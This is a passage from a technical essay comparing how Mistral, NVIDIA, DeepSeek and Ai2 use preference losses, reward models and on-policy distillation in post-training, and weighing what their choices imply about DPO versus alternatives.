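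Mistral made two further changes for stability. It adjusted the reward model's temperature, which divides the log-odds. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would turn a probability of 95% into 81% and halve the target margin. Mistral also rescaled the loss so that the result depends less on $\beta$. A ranking that includes standard DPO doesn't necessarily apply to a version with all these changes.

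Mistral found that online preference training matched human preferences significantly better than offline training, but *Ministral 3* gives no figures for this comparison. It also reports no test of IPO or SimPO, so Mistral's choice of DPO is not evidence against Calandriello and colleagues' finding that IPO does better online with such labels.

Mistral trains its reasoning models with GRPO, then online DPO. GRPO starts with mathematics, code and visual problems, then moves to general prompts, where a language model checks each response against a rubric and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets. These models still lagged in ordinary conversation, so Mistral added online DPO, hiding the model's reasoning from the reward model. The 8B and 14B models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3B model didn't improve much on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's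 own human evaluations, so Mistral released its online DPO version too.

### NVIDIA and DeepSeek use preferences to train judges

For its recent models, NVIDIA uses preference pairs to train the reward model instead of the policy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it scores a response. NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on human preference data and a synthetic safety dataset, then used it to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA cites evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Its own controlled study had shown that online training can go badly with a weak reward model.

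The company also merged its reinforcement-learning stages. Earlier models trained on different tasks in separate stages, while the new ones train on all tasks together with GRPO (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). In the latest models, a program or a reward model scores each response, depending on the task, and all the rewards feed into the same update (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Human preference is one source of reward among several in such a system, and a DPO stage would need separate code and tuning.

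According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in early 2025 with GRPO and rule-based rewards because it had found that a neural reward model might be exploited during large-scale training. For open-ended writing, which rules can't judge, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rubrics and has the model being trained judge its own answers. Reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the judgments. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

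### Preferences can reach the final model through a teacher

DeepSeek and NVIDIA now train several specialist models and combine them through on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) generates a response, and a specialist teacher computes its own probability for each token. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers it for the others. DeepSeek combines more than ten teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) introduced a similar stage at NVIDIA.

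One of the teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super specialises in chat and human preferences. NVIDIA trained it mainly with reinforcement learning on scores from a generative reward model. In the previous generation, the reward model compared the policy's responses with one another. It now compares each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B. As with online and offline IPO, changing what the responses are compared with could favour a different policy if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

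On-policy distillation is closely related to RLHF, which amounts to minimising the policy's KL divergence from the best policy, $\pi^*$. Distillation minimises the same divergence with the teacher in place of $\pi^*$, so it is equivalent to RLHF with the reward that DPO's formula would assign to the teacher. (In practice, NVIDIA's update treats the earlier tokens of a response as fixed, so its steps differ from those of full RLHF, but matching the teacher is still the best solution.)

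A preference loss could return through this route, because the method works with any teacher, including one trained with DPO or IPO. The result would then depend on how well the teacher judges the student's own responses, token by token. The rankings in academic papers instead measure how well a trained model writes.

NVIDIA's pipeline also stays close to fully online training. Its reasoning teacher trains on responses that are at most two updates old, and its teacher for agent tasks trains on responses at most one update old. During distillation, the student's responses may be one update behind. The academic experiments that generate new data at every step are therefore the closest match to this setup, and none of them tested SimPO.

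### Why a missing loss is weak evidence

The recipes show how differently the four developers use preference data:

| Source | Developer | Preference loss | Author of the responses | Source of labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | Ai2 | Length-normalised DPO, before reinforcement learning | Mostly other models | GPT-4o |
| *Olmo 3* | Ai2 | DPO, before reinforcement learning | Mostly other models | Size of the model that wrote the response; a GPT judge for some chat pairs |
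| *Olmo Hybrid* | Ai2 | DPO, as the last stage | Same pairs as Olmo 3's chat models | Same as Olmo 3's chat models |
| *Ministral 3* | Mistral | Online DPO, as the last stage | Current policy | Pairwise reward model |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | NVIDIA | None listed | Current or very recent policy | Programs, reward models and, for Super, teachers |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek | None listed | Current policy | Programs, the model's own judgments and teachers |

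Only Ai2 and Mistral chose a preference loss for the models in the table, so the other two developers provide no evidence on whether DPO beats SimPO or IPO at scale. Suppose a developer adopts a new loss 30% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it isn't, since switching takes work either way. Starting from even odds, the probability that the loss is better falls to 38% if two developers don't adopt it, but only to 44% if one of them was just following the other. These figures are invented, but when developers are slow to switch for other reasons, the absence of a loss from their models is only weak evidence against it.

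Their choices are also not independent. *Olmo 3* builds on the datasets and methods of *Tulu 3*, and Mistral took online DPO from Guo and colleagues. All four developers use DeepSeek's GRPO or a variant of it. A method with working code and known settings has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

The move to GRPO isn't good evidence against preference losses either. In Meta's experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO did about as well as GRPO on mathematics once it trained on samples from the current model. GRPO has a practical advantage over the simplest form of online DPO when rewards only mark answers right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, two attempts produce one correct and one incorrect answer only 9.5% of the time, and otherwise there is no pair to learn from. With 16 attempts, the number NVIDIA uses, the chance of getting both kinds of answer is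 56%. Online DPO could also draw 16 samples, but it would then be less simple. A chat reward model can nearly always rank two responses, which may be why Mistral uses GRPO for reasoning problems and online DPO for conversation.

A developer with limited hardware also has reason to keep offline DPO, even if an online method would produce a somewhat better model, because offline DPO needs no new responses during training. When Ai2 trained its 32B reasoning model with reinforcement learning, it used about five times as much GPU capacity to generate responses as to update the model.

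None of these recipes covers the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. We therefore can't tell from the recipes which preference losses those companies use, or whether they use any. Google researchers ran several of the comparisons discussed earlier, including the one with 17 algorithms, but the method that performs best in a paper may never have been used to train Gemini.

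Even if one of these companies named its loss, the name alone wouldn't be enough to test an offline ranking. Mistral names DPO but changes its labels and scaling, and doesn't report $\beta$. To test a ranking properly, a developer would have to tune two losses separately in its own pipeline and publish both results. *Tulu 3* comes closest, but it compared preference losses on a fixed public dataset, so its results can't show how the losses would rank on fresh samples.
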